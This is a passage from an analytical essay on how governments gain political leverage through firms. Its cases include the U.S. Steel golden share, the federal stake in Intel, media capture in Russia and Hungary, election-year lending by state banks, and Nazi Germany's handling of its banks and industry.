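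David Burritt, the chief executive, later gave a different account. He said in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company* that Trump had not vetoed the decision on Granite City, and that the company had since restarted a blast furnace there because customers wanted more steel. In April 2026 he told the news site Semafor that the golden share had not changed the company's strategy (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*).

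Two months later a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share in the past year and, if not, whether it had affected the company's decisions indirectly. He replied, "A little bit," according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. His answer fits the second part of the question better, because he went on to indicate that the government had never needed to use the veto.

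Burritt and the White House can both be right that there was no formal veto, since a threat to block a decision is not a veto. They still disagree about whether the threat mattered. Burritt's explanation about demand accounts for the furnace, which restarted months later, but not for why the company dropped its plan for the slabs within weeks of announcing it. Each side also had a reason to slant its account, because the White House wanted a win in Illinois and a chief executive does not want customers to think the president runs his plants. The threat probably changed the decision.

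It is harder to say whether the threat worked because of the share. U.S. Steel insisted that it was complying with the agreement, and it may have thought that halting the slabs without layoffs did not count as idling the plant, but it never tested that reading. The company also depends on steel tariffs, which Burritt calls a "game changer" and Lutnick's department enforces, so an angry president could have hurt it even without the share.

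Even so, the formal right seems to have mattered most. The White House cited it in the threat, and Burritt concedes that he would need approval to close a plant. Better evidence will come after June 2027, when the veto over Granite City ends but the tariffs and the friendly phone calls may continue. If the company shuts the plant soon afterwards, the veto was probably what kept it open.

Since Granite City, the veto seems mainly to have given U.S. Steel a reason to consult the government. Lutnick described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out". He said that when the company considers cuts, officials talk with it and look for a way to grow instead, and that Burritt can call him or the president to settle a question. The listed vetoes don't require the company to discuss cost savings in general, but its managers have good reason to do so because they may one day need permission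 to close a plant.

### The union's contract

The golden share protects American jobs, but it does not stop U.S. Steel from moving union work to its non-union plants in the United States. This was what the United Steelworkers feared most about the takeover, and the union had to bargain over it itself when its contract with the company came up for renewal in 2026.

Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, thought the golden share would help the union. Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University said it gave the union leverage over terms that are normally hard to bargain over, and that workers started with some protections they would otherwise have had to win. He also called it a "wild card" in the hands of a president who is not committed to unions. Others expected it to make U.S. Steel more cautious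 about wages, since the company could no longer freely adjust its investment if business worsened.

In July, US Steel offered an 18% rise over five years. The old contract expired on 1 September, but union members kept working under an extension. In November the two sides reached a tentative deal covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. The World Socialist Web Site, which urges workers to vote the deal down, gives the annual rises as 5%, 4%, 4% and 5% in *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026), which compounds to 19.2% over four years. The union had not set a date for the ratification vote when it announced the deal.

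Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker with no golden share, had settled days earlier. Its workers were to get more than 18%, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026), and the World Socialist Web Site says the annual rises were identical to those at U.S. Steel. The golden share therefore does not appear to have raised wages. The comparison is imperfect, because the union negotiated with both companies at once and could use protections at one to press the other. Susan Schurman of Rutgers University had expected a settlement at U.S. Steel to put pressure on Cleveland-Cliffs, but Cleveland-Cliffs settled first.

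U.S. Steel committed $4.5 billion to sites that the union represents, and the union said this gave its members more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The government can veto a cut in Nippon's total investment, but the union used the threat of a difficult negotiation to get some of the money spent where its members work. Its chief negotiator, Bernie Hall, credited the members' solidarity. Neither the veto nor the company's good relations with Washington clearly changed the result.

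### The Intel stake

The government has a large claim on the value of Intel, the American chipmaker, but very few formal powers over the company, which is almost the reverse of its position at U.S. Steel.

Under the August 2025 agreement, the US government receives up to 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.87 billion. Most of this was money it had already agreed to pay Intel as grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to investors, describes the shares as a condition for the Commerce Department to let the payments go ahead.

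| Part of the deal | Payment | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants paid early | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a government chip programme | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, held in escrow until Intel is paid | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The government bought its Intel shares below the market price, so the deal diluted the other shareholders. If Intel does not receive all the Secure Enclave money in time, half of the shares still in escrow go to the government for nothing, whatever the reason for the shortfall.

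In exchange, the department released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its obligations under the main grant agreement. The government thus seems to have replaced written conditions with ownership, but the shares gave it little control. In its press release, Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board opposes.

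That promise makes Intel's directors harder for other shareholders to replace. If every share is voted, 9.9% of the votes always go to the board, so a rival slate of directors needs 50 of the remaining 90.1 percentage points. That is 55.5% of the other votes, up from a bare majority before the promise.

The government may vote as it likes when a proposal would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be very wide, because the government can make almost any proposal damage the relationship by objecting strongly enough. It would still have less than a tenth of the votes, so it could win only a close contest.

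A warrant gives the government more influence over one decision, whether Intel keeps majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. For five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51%. Exercising the warrant would raise the government's stake in Intel to about 14.6%, based on the number of shares at the time of the deal. Intel remains free to sell the foundry, but if its shares stood at $30, the sale would let the government buy $7.2 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. At $20 or below, the warrant would not deter a sale. Unlike the government's veto at U.S. Steel, the warrant can only penalize a decision, and the penalty grows as Intel's share price rises.

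In the filing, Intel told investors that the government's stake, together with its power over the laws and regulations affecting the company, might substantially limit future deals. It also warned that other countries, where it made 76% of its sales, could impose new restrictions on it because the US government was a large shareholder. The warnings show that Intel's lawyers regarded the stake and the regulatory power as a combined risk, but not that Intel has changed its plans, since companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

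Intel would also have trouble enforcing the government's obligations. The department can amend the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws. According to the filing, enforcement against a government is "inherently uncertain", and Congress, the courts or a later administration might find the whole deal unauthorised.

Intel's relationship with the government explains more about its case than the voting rights do. Intel issued the shares because the department controlled money the company needed, just as U.S. Steel issued the golden share because its buyer needed permission. In both cases the government used a company's dependence on it, the weakest instrument in the table, to get a stronger one. The golden share was strong enough to matter on its own, but at Intel, apart from the warrant, it is hard to name a business decision that the government can now control and could not influence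 before.

Some press reports have described officials looking for customers for Intel. If the reports are accurate, officials are giving Intel help that the filing's summary of the deal does not require and that an ordinary 9.9% shareholder could hardly provide. A chip buyer who gets a call from the Commerce Department has to think about tariffs and export licences, whether or not the department owns any Intel stock. The shares may still affect which calls officials make, because orders for Intel, unlike orders for its American competitors, now add to the value of the government's holding.

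## How control of firms has been used on voters, workers and the press

A president who can veto plant closures can protect jobs in a state he needs to win. If he had similar rights over a television channel, he could protect himself more directly. Premise 2, that people who control firms use that control for political ends, is easiest to test on firms that voters or newspapers depend on for news, jobs, credit or supplies they cannot get elsewhere.

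Such tests have to separate the effects of ownership from those of a government's other powers, since a state that owns a bank also controls tax inspectors and police. The most useful studies compare firms with different owners under the same government, or follow one firm as its owner's loyalties change.

### Russian television

Whoever controls a television channel chooses its managers, and they choose what goes on the evening news. When Russia elected its parliament in December 1999, the main state channels promoted Unity, a party founded that autumn to support the government. NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government, and it gave the opposition much better coverage.

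NTV's signal reached about three-quarters of the population. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared the 1999 election results in places that could and could not receive it. The comparison is fair only if the signal's reach was unrelated to local politics. They argue that its reach was close to accidental, after accounting for measurable differences between places, because NTV had inherited much of its transmitter network from a Soviet educational channel that was planned without elections in mind.

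Where people could watch NTV, the vote share of Unity, the government party, was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The effect on Unity was very large, given that it won about 23% of the vote nationally. If the effect were the same everywhere, taking NTV off the air would have added roughly 0.75 × 8.9 = 6.7 points to Unity's national result.

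Because viewers did not choose where the transmitters stood, government opponents' preference for the opposition's channel would not explain the differences between places. Enikolopov and colleagues also had a survey of individual voters, in which 73% of respondents could receive NTV and 61% watched it. About 11% intended to vote for Unity and 28% later reported having done so, which suggests that many people decided late. NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had meant to vote a month earlier.

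The 8.9-point estimate measures the effect of what NTV broadcast. It is not evidence that a government needs to own a channel to change its output, because a ban would have removed the same programmes. NTV took sides under Gusinsky, so the estimate also shows how much a private owner could influence an election.

The government's side gained control of NTV in 2001 through Gazprom, the gas company whose largest shareholder was the Russian state. Gazprom had bought a stake in NTV in the 1990s and guaranteed loans to Gusinsky's holding company, Media-Most. When Media-Most could not repay, Gazprom had to pay the lender, and it took more NTV shares to settle what Media-Most then owed it. By early 2001 it held 46%, and a court had frozen the votes of another 19% that Media-Most had pledged against its debts. On 3 April Gazprom held a shareholders' meeting and replaced the board. Eleven days later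 the new managers took over the offices, and many journalists left.

Armed police raided Media-Most in May 2000, days after Vladimir Putin's inauguration as president, and prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days in June. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to Gazprom. An annex to the contract, endorsed by the press minister, promised to end the criminal case. Gusinsky then went abroad and disowned the deal. Media-Most's debts were real, and a creditor may enforce them, but in *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had used his detention to pressure him into selling.

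Gazprom therefore got its shares in NTV in large part through coercion, but owning them let it replace the people who ran the newsroom while the channel stayed on the air with its name and audience. Several of NTV's best-known journalists moved to TV-6, a smaller channel controlled by another businessman, Boris Berezovsky. A minority shareholder in TV-6, a pension fund linked to the oil company Lukoil, asked the courts to liquidate TV-6, and the channel went off the air in January 2002.

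### Hungarian newspapers and state advertising

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, relied more on money than on police. Businessmen close to his party, Fidesz, owned newspapers and billboards, and state-owned firms bought advertising from them. Ministers did not need to tell editors what to print, because the newspapers' owners knew that the advertising depended on friendly coverage of the government, and the newspapers provided it.

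*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) documents favours in both directions between government and media. To measure the government's favours, Szeidl and Szucs compared where state-owned and private firms advertised. If state-owned firms advertised in a newspaper only because its readers were worth reaching, private firms should have wanted to reach those readers too. The 2016 draft reports that state-owned firms tilted their advertising heavily towards connected newspapers and billboards under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones.

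The Hungarian daily *Magyar Nemzet* changed its coverage after its owner, Lajos Simicska, fell out with Orbán in public in 2015. Simicska had been close to Orbán and had helped to build Fidesz's media. Before the break, the paper covered corruption less than the opposition's newspaper did, and afterwards the gap disappeared. It turned from a supporter of the government into a firm critic within a day, according to Interia's *Pilne zmiany na Węgrzech. Masowe zwolnienia w mediach, które uprawiały propagandę*, a Polish account of the Hungarian media. The paper's owner and the country's government were still the same, and a change in what readers wanted poorly explains such a sudden turn.

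This is good evidence for premise 2 about private owners, but it doesn't show whether Simicska had been printing what he believed or what the government paid for. Szeidl and Szucs used a statistical model to separate the two motives, based on changes in coverage under the same owner, and found that both mattered. The distinction matters because cutting off the money would change an owner's coverage only if he had been selling it.

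The comparison of state and private advertisers comes fairly close to isolating the effect of state ownership, since both faced the same government and newspapers. But ministries can also buy advertising without owning a firm. Under Orbán the government was the country's largest advertiser, and pro-Fidesz outlets received up to 90% of state advertising revenue, according to a study by the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor cited in KSAT's *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026).

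In their 2017 draft, Szeidl and Szucs describe a first phase in which one connected investor, Simicska, controlled the favoured media. His break with Orbán's government ended the favours on both sides, and a new arrangement followed. Orbán's dependence on a single rich man had proved risky for both men.

In 2018, Hungarian media owners friendly to Viktor Orbán's government gave hundreds of outlets to a foundation known as KESMA. Frognews' *Мадяр спира и преструктурира държавните медии в Унгария. Защо е задължително това?*, a Bulgarian report, says the transfer was called a "donation" and that the government declared the merger strategic, which exempted it from competition rules. Owners who valued the outlets for their profits would be unlikely to have given them away unless they expected something else in return. A foundation suited Orbán because it had no owner who might quarrel with him.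 Interia puts the group at about 500 outlets and says that up to half of its advertising income came from the state.

Orbán and his party, Fidesz, controlled about 80% of Hungary's media market by the end of his rule, according to an independent analysis reported by KSAT. He still lost the April 2026 election by a landslide.

The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, stopped state advertising, and outlets friendly to the previous government shrank almost at once because their audiences could not pay for them at their old size. EFE's *El fin del dinero público causa cientos de despidos en medios afines* cites Hungarian press reports that more than 400 people lost their jobs in two days in June at Mediaworks, the foundation's main publisher. Interia expected the same cuts to affect about 10% of some 1,800 employees. Several titles closed or left print, and *Magyar Nemzet*, which had returned to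 the previous government's side after Simicska gave up his media business, became a weekly.

Magyar also used the powers of an owner. His government suspended the news on public radio and television and replaced much of the management before broadcasts resumed. It then gave up some of that control. Under a law that parliament passed by 145 votes to 39, a nine-member council exercises the state's ownership rights over the public broadcaster and the news agency. Governing and opposition parties each nominate three members, and professional media organisations nominate the other three, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*. The council chooses the chief executives, and recent politicians cannot apply.

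The government has kept more direct control over another part of the press. It abolished a group of foundations that Orbán's government had endowed with public assets, including the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, which owned the conservative news site *Mandiner*. 444's *Kármán Andráshoz kerülhet a Mandiner kiadója és az MCC Mol- és Richter-részvénycsomagja* (2026) reported on a draft decree that would put *Mandiner*'s holding company under the finance minister. Népszava's *Visszavette a Tisza-kormány a megszüntetett kekvák vagyonát, és szétosztotta a tárcák között* reported that the decree was published in August and included that company. Taking back public property is reasonable, but it leaves a minister with ownership rights over an outlet that leans towards the opposition, with no council between them.

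Private owners on the other side of Hungarian politics could also use their control quietly. Gábor Holló, the owner of Hungary's largest news aggregator, Hírkereső, admitted that its algorithm had marked down right-wing outlets by 0.5% a week since 2022, according to the Armenian report *Հունգարական լրատվամիջոցները խառնաշփոթի մեջ են* (mitk.am, 2026). If that is right, the outlets lost readers for about four years without being able to say why.

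### Jobs and the ballot

An employer can punish a political opponent without any law against opposition by dismissing her, passing her over for promotion or refusing to hire her. But he has to know which side she is on, and the secret ballot is meant to keep him from finding out.

Several million Venezuelans signed a petition for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. In 2004 his government distributed the list of signatories throughout the state bureaucracy, so officials could see who had opposed him. In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list to people in household surveys. They found that after the list came out, the earnings of those it identified as opponents fell by 5%, or about two and a half weeks' pay a year, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

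People who sign petitions against a president would often have earned different amounts from people who don't anyway. The timing matters because a permanent difference between the groups would have shown up before the list was released as well as after it. Another shock that hit the opposition's supporters in the same months could still distort the result.

If politics decides who gets a job, some people end up in jobs that others would do better. In the working paper, Hsieh and colleagues also give what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the productivity the country loses this way, around 3% of GDP. This estimate depends on much stronger assumptions than their estimate of the fall in earnings.

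The 5% estimate for Venezuela combines the effect of state ownership with other effects, so it is weak evidence about ownership alone. The state could refuse signatories jobs at companies it controlled, such as the oil company PDVSA, but officials with the list could also refuse them contracts or permits, and a private employer might avoid them to stay on good terms with the government.

In Russia, politicians used employers to get people to the polls. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014) surveyed employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of the employers had engaged in some form of political mobilisation.

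Workers may not want to tell a stranger that their boss pressured them, so the three researchers also used list experiments, as Reuter and colleagues explain in later work. In these experiments, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement. If, hypothetically, the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement would be true of about 20% of respondents, and none of them would have had to admit it directly. Across their surveys and experiments, workplace mobilisation affected up to 25% of employed Russian voters.

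The figure covers mobilisation that varies widely in seriousness, from managers reminding staff to vote to managers threatening their bonuses. It also counts people who were pressured but would have voted the same way anyway.

Frye and colleagues found that employers pressured workers most often at firms that were themselves vulnerable to the state, for example because they depended on it for money. Firms whose assets could not be moved were also more exposed, as were firms in places where other work was scarce. A mine cannot be moved away from its ore, for example, and its miners have to stay if nobody else is hiring. Employers concentrated on the workers who depended on them most.

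Officials can informally pressure managers without the state owning shares, and managers can then pressure workers through the ordinary power of running a firm. Russia's government could therefore use private companies for elections without buying them. Employers also have an advantage over party activists because they control jobs and can reach people through their colleagues, according to PoliSciData's *Who Wins Clientelism?*, which summarises the same researchers' comparison of Russia and Venezuela.

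### Loans before elections

Bank lending provides the cleanest tests of the effect of ownership, because state-owned and private banks share the same government, regulator and economy. A politician who controls a bank can have it lend more before an election. Borrowers then have the money by election day, and most of the bad loans appear afterwards.

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, used data on individual banks in many countries. In simplified form, he estimated this difference:

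effect = (change in state banks' lending in election years) − (change in private banks' lending in election years)

Dinç found that state-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11% of a state bank's loan portfolio. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of a boom that leads all banks to lend more. Dinç also controlled for economic conditions and for differences between banks.

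That does not quite prove that politicians ordered the loans. State banks have different customers from private banks, and those customers might want more credit around elections for their own reasons, such as to build public works that governments like to finish before polling day. Evidence on where the money goes helps distinguish these explanations.

In India, the economist Shawn Cole found that farm credit from state-owned banks rose by 5–10 percentage points in election years, and rose most in districts with especially close races. Neither private banks in election years nor state banks in other years showed this pattern, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Political Credit Cycles* (2009). Farmers' need for credit is unlikely to explain an election-year rise that was limited to state banks and largest in close districts. Elections also affected whether borrowers repaid,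 and the extra loans had no measurable effect on farm output.

A state bank can influence companies that the state does not own. Using data on individual factories in Brazil, Carvalho (2014) found in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* that firms eligible for government bank loans took on more workers in politically attractive regions just before competitive elections. These firms also borrowed more from government banks on favourable terms, and later added fewer jobs in other regions. Carvalho concludes that politicians used the loans to move employment to places where it could help them. A politician with a loss-making plant in his constituency could get a similar result without any rights in the plant if he controlled its bank.

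*Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets*, a later paper on Brazil, examined a broad push by government banks to lend more. Credit rose sharply, but employment growth at the borrowing firms barely changed, and these firms were more likely to default than comparable firms that had borrowed from private banks. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because a loan offered as part of a political bargain might require the borrower to hire people in a particular place, while a general expansion of credit does not.

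*Elections and economic cycles* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) finds that lending to companies by Turkey's state-owned banks has followed the electoral calendar since the governing AKP came to power in the early 2000s, and that the pattern differed between provinces according to their political affiliation. Local government budgets do not seem to have followed the electoral calendar over the same period. This fits the argument that politicians would rather lose a state firm's profit than pay a visible subsidy.

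Elections also affect how governments regulate private banks. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. A government can thus time these decisions to suit itself without owning any bank shares, but ownership also lets it choose who gets new loans.

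These studies show that politicians, or bankers who wanted to please them, behaved as if lending won elections. That is enough for premise 2, but none of the studies measures votes, so they do not show that the loans won elections.

### Newsprint in Mexico

Daily newspapers need a steady supply of paper, and few can afford to store much of it. A sole supplier can punish a newspaper by delivering late, reducing its allocation or demanding immediate payment of its debts, all of which can pass for ordinary commercial decisions.

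Mexico's government created PIPSA, a company to make and import newsprint, in 1935. The country had previously depended on a private monopoly, the San Rafael paper factory, and publishers had suffered from rising prices and poor distribution. PIPSA was thus partly a remedy for private power over the press. It helped newspapers by supplying cheap paper on credit, but this also left many of them in debt to a company the government controlled.

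The monopoly lasted about 55 years. In April 1990 President Carlos Salinas de Gortari allowed newspapers to import their own paper, subject to a 15% tariff. Alejandro Junco, the publisher of the Monterrey newspaper *El Norte*, had fought the monopoly for two decades and called the decision "very significant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint*. The Inter American Press Association, a publishers' group, wrote in *Mexico* (1990) that PIPSA was no longer a constant threat to the press, though the government still owned it.

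A threat of this kind can work without being carried out, which makes it hard to measure. If editors hold back an offending article, they keep their paper supply and no shortage appears in the records. But they might also hold it back because they fear something else or have been paid to.

*The Kept Mexican Press* (Nieman Reports, 1992) argues that cash handouts to publishers, editors and reporters, along with officials' threats to withdraw advertising, encouraged journalists to censor themselves. It rejects foreigners' long-held belief that the government controlled newspapers through PIPSA, the newsprint supplier.

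The essay describes a press that was still servile two years after newsprint imports became legal, so by then PIPSA's monopoly was not needed to keep it that way. The monopoly had probably given PIPSA real power over publishers earlier, since Junco would hardly have spent twenty years fighting a company that had no hold over him. Most likely, the government controlled most publishers through payments and advertising, and kept its power over newsprint in reserve for the few who refused the money.

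Regulation could also have restored the control over newsprint that the state once had through its ownership of PIPSA. While Salinas was president, a draft environmental rule set newsprint standards that would have banned imports and given PIPSA its monopoly back, according to the Inter American Press Association. The government admitted that the draft had flaws. The free-expression network IFEX reported that a 1996 presidential decree raised the import duty from 6% to 15%, which the association said favoured PIPSA.

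Argentina's government got a similar hold by decree. In March 1949, it announced that it would seize and distribute all newsprint in the country and enforce a page limit, despite protests from the independent newspapers *La Prensa* and *La Nación*, according to *Protests By Critical Newspapers Overridden*, a newspaper report from the time. President Juan Perón did not need to own a paper company to do this, but the newspapers knew he was responsible, and readers abroad learned of it the next day.

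Private suppliers can have this power too. In 2026 the left-wing Hungarian daily *Népszava* lost its print edition after Mediaworks, which printed and distributed it, cancelled the contract over a debt of 342 million forints (about €963,000), according to mitk.am. Any printer might drop a customer that owed it that much, but a newspaper whose printer belongs to its political opponents can expect little patience when it falls behind on its bills.

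### The size of the effects, and what limited them

The estimates come in different units, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Case | Comparison | Result | Does it isolate ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, Russia | Places with and without NTV in 1999 | Government party −8.9 points, opposition +6.3, turnout −3.8 | No; it isolates the channel's content |
| Newspapers, Hungary | State and private advertisers; one newspaper before and after its owner's break with Orbán | State firms favoured connected media; less coverage of corruption until the break | Partly |
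| Jobs, Venezuela | Signatories before and after the list's release | Earnings −5%, employment −1.3 points | No |
| Jobs, Russia | Surveys of employers and workers | Just under a quarter of employers engaged in political mobilisation | No |
| Credit, many countries | State and private banks in election years | Lending up by about 11% of the loan portfolio | Mostly |
| Credit, India | State and private banks, by district and year | Farm credit up 5–10 points, most in close districts | Mostly |
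| Credit, Brazil | Firms eligible for government loans and other firms | More jobs in favoured regions before close elections | Partly |
| Newsprint, Mexico | None; accounts from publishers and journalists | No estimate | No |

Control of news has the largest demonstrated effect on an election, and NTV's 8.9 points would have changed the outcome of many close ones. The evidence that ownership itself makes the difference is strongest for banks, but there the effect on votes was not measured. Because the evidence on votes and the evidence on ownership come from different cases, a sceptic can accept every number in the table and still doubt that owning firms has ever won an election. That seems too sceptical, given how much NTV's programmes mattered and how completely its new shareholder changed the staff who made them.

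In most of these cases, control of a firm had less effect on people who had alternatives to that firm. Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less influence on people who used other sources of political news or knew more about politics, and more on pensioners, who watched much more television than people with jobs. A Mexican publisher with access to imported paper had less to fear from PIPSA. In Russia, employers pressured workers less often where other jobs were easy to find.

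Glavcom's *Медіаімперія Орбана розвалилась*, a Ukrainian account based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Magyar got round Hungary's pro-Orbán media through social networks and mass meetings. It also reports that independent newsrooms survived largely on crowdfunding and published investigations of corruption that shaped the campaign. Orbán's defeat shows that control of 80% of a media market does not guarantee victory. That control may still have helped him win three earlier elections while he was building and using it, but nobody can rerun those with a freer press to find out. Fakti's *Hungary* reports that some of the independent outlets have since lost donors who gave only while Orbán was in power. These outlets may therefore be weaker when a future government tries the same thing.

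*Vote Mobilization at Work*, a later paper on Russia and several middle-income countries, finds that employers' pressure on workers brings out votes but loses a party support among the wider public, most of whom dislike the practice. Media freedom reduces such pressure by making exposure more likely. A government that controls the main news outlets can therefore use employers this way with less risk of losing public support.

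## Whether ownership or coercion does the work

Russia's government got private employers to bring out voters without buying their firms. A government that can command private firms may not need to own them, and the political power that seems to come from owning shares may come instead from controlling the police, tax inspectors and import licences. Ownership may also not be enough, since some governments have owned a company outright and still failed to control it. Nazi Germany and China are the best cases for the view that ownership is unnecessary, and Norway and Venezuela for the view that it is insufficient.

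### The Nazi government sells its banks

The German state became a large shareholder during the Depression, when the last governments of the Weimar Republic took over a big industrial group and the leading commercial banks. Bel (2010) shows in *Against the mainstream* that the Nazi government, which took office in 1933, sold these holdings when no other Western capitalist country was systematically selling state holdings.

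| Company | State's holding before the sales | Shares sold (million Reichsmarks) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank | 97% | 141 | 1936–37 |
| Commerzbank | 71% | 57 | 1936–37 |
| Deutsche Bank | 38.5% | 50 | 1935–37 |
| United Steelworks | 52%, cut to under 25% in a reorganisation | about 100 | 1936 |

The party's programme had instead proposed nationalising trusts and banks. Bel explains the sales mainly by the need for money and for support from industry. Public spending almost doubled between the fiscal years 1933/34 and 1936/37, largely because of rearmament, and by the end of that period revenue covered only about 61% of it.

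The money from the sales may have mattered less than Bel thinks. He traces sales worth 595.5 million Reichsmarks over four fiscal years, but spending exceeded revenue by about 18.3 billion in the first three of those years. The sales therefore covered at most about 3% of the gap. The evidence for political favours is circumstantial but suggestive. The reorganisation of United Steelworks left Fritz Thyssen in the leading position, and he was one of only two big industrialists who had backed the Nazis before they dominated politics. A Hamburg syndicate bought the state's shares in a shipping line after the city's shipowners had joined the party as a group.

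Neither motive explains why a dictatorship was willing to give up the control that came with owning its banks. It seems to have found another way to control them. A committee of inquiry heard party radicals argue for nationalising the whole banking system, while senior finance officials and private bankers wanted private ownership with stricter supervision. The officials and bankers won, and the German Bank Act of 1934 gave the government tight control over private banks. The big sales followed. In 1937 the magazine *The Banker*, which Bel quotes, reported that control of the banks was now complete and the government was "no longer interested in holding their shares".

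Britain followed the same order in telecoms half a century later, although its regulator was meant to be independent of ministers. In Germany, regulation also applied more widely than control through shareholding had. The state had interfered a good deal at Dresdner Bank, where it owned nearly all the shares, and only slightly at Deutsche Bank, but the Bank Act covered both.

Bel quotes Hitler as asking why he should socialise banks and factories when "we socialize human beings". The quotation comes from Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official whose accounts of his conversations with Hitler many historians distrust. The government's actions fit the remark well enough, whether or not Hitler made it.

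Some of what Bel calls privatisation moved services to the Nazi Party. The German Labour Front, legally a separate party organisation, took over factory health inspections and the supervision of vocational training. Membership was nominally voluntary but compulsory in practice, and estimates of the Front's 1937 income, which was outside the state budget, range from 240 to 360 million Reichsmarks. "Private ownership" is a loose description of this arrangement, since party leaders gained both the money and the control.

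### Private title, public orders

*Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s* (Temin, 1991) describes how the Nazi state told private companies what to make. Officials signed long-term contracts to buy an industry's output at fixed prices. The government froze prices in October 1936, capped dividends at 6% and held interest at 4.5%, so high profits no longer drew money to a company. Officials also decided who got steel.

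When the Deckenbach mine in the Ruhr wanted to expand in 1937, the planning office issued an order specifying the type, amount, and priority of the steel it could acquire. The standard form included a warning that getting materials for any purpose outside the plan counted as economic sabotage. A manager who ignored the warning risked a concentration camp or death.

Temin concludes that the Nazis treated property as conditional on its use. On farms, the state fixed prices and delivery quotas and banned the sale of land. He cites Grossman and Hart and writes that ownership, in the sense of discretion over operations, "was put into escrow". Farmers still held title to their land, but the state had taken most of the residual control.

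The Soviet Union offers a comparison, because there the state owned the factories too. Temin divides each country's national product by use.

| Share of national product | Germany 1928 | Germany 1937 | Soviet Union 1928 | Soviet Union 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 69% | 56% | 83% | 61% |
| Investment | 20% | 23% | 10% | 21% |
| Government services, including defence | 11% | 20% | 6% | 18% |

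By 1937 the German and Soviet economies divided their output in almost the same way, although the Soviet state owned industry and the German state mostly did not. This is strong evidence that a dictatorship can redirect an economy without owning it. But the comparison covers only two countries, and the totals don't show large differences between them. German real wages in 1937 were about the same as in 1928, while Soviet real wages, on one measure, had fallen to about 60% of their earlier level.

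Ownership did not give Soviet planners reliable information either. Capital was almost free to state enterprises, so they asked for as much as they could handle, and planners who knew this routinely cut the requests by 30% or 40%. This fits fairly well with Grossman and Hart's assumption that a buyer learns nothing new about a company by buying it.

### Fear or profit

Historians disagree about how much force the German system needed. In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue that companies kept ample scope to plan their own production and investment, despite rationing and licences. Even for war-related projects, they write, the state generally respected freedom of contract and let companies choose among several kinds of contract. One reason was that the regime believed private property made firms more efficient.

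Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, accepts that the regime preferred to pay. He rejects what he takes to be the rest of their argument, that companies could refuse an offer without suffering for it and that executives never took threats of nationalisation seriously. Executives had examples to learn from:

- In 1933 the state forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers. (Temin puts Hugo Junkers's refusal to cooperate in 1934, and says the state compensated him.)
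- In 1934 the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, compelled unwilling companies to fund Brabag, a new producer of synthetic fuel.
- In 1937 Hermann Göring, who ran the Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, took the Salzgitter iron ore fields from the steel companies. He overcame their resistance by hinting that he would use the sabotage laws against their leaders.
- In 1939 the government appointed a commissar with authority to dictate how much coal the mines produced and who received it.

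Hayes's best evidence comes from the executives' own papers. In October 1938 Göring demanded another billion Reichsmarks of exports and threatened to put a state commissioner in charge of the economy. A memorandum of a meeting of industrialists that month, apparently written by Ernst Poensgen, the chairman of United Steelworks, warned that expropriation "will not be avoidable" if the state found their performance unsatisfactory. Poensgen was more worried than ever about losing his company, even though the state had sold its last shares in it two years earlier.

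According to Hayes, most executives worried less about seizure than about competitors. When the chemical company IG Farben expanded its output of synthetic fibres too slowly, five new regional producers appeared with quasi-public finance. In 1940 its managers argued for joining an aluminium project in occupied Norway because a state company might otherwise take their place. Hayes thinks IG Farben would have invested in synthetic rubber anyway because it expected profits, but not as fast as the state wanted, and not at Auschwitz, where the state insisted on building the plant.

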